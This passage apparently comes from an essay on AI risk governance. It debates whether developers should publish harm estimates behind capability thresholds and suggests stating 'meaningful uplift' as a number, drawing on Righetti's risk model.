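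The modellers reply that harm estimates can inform capability thresholds without determining whether a model is released. A developer that leaves out the estimate still has to judge how much harm a capability could do, but outsiders can't see or challenge that judgement. This is a good argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for relying on them, because a developer could choose inputs that favour a release.

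Developers could make their thresholds more precise without accepting a whole risk model. A company that uses the phrase "meaningful uplift" could say whether it means one extra science graduate in 100 succeeding in the laboratory, or ten. In Righetti's model, ten extra successes would add ten times as much risk as one if nothing else changed.
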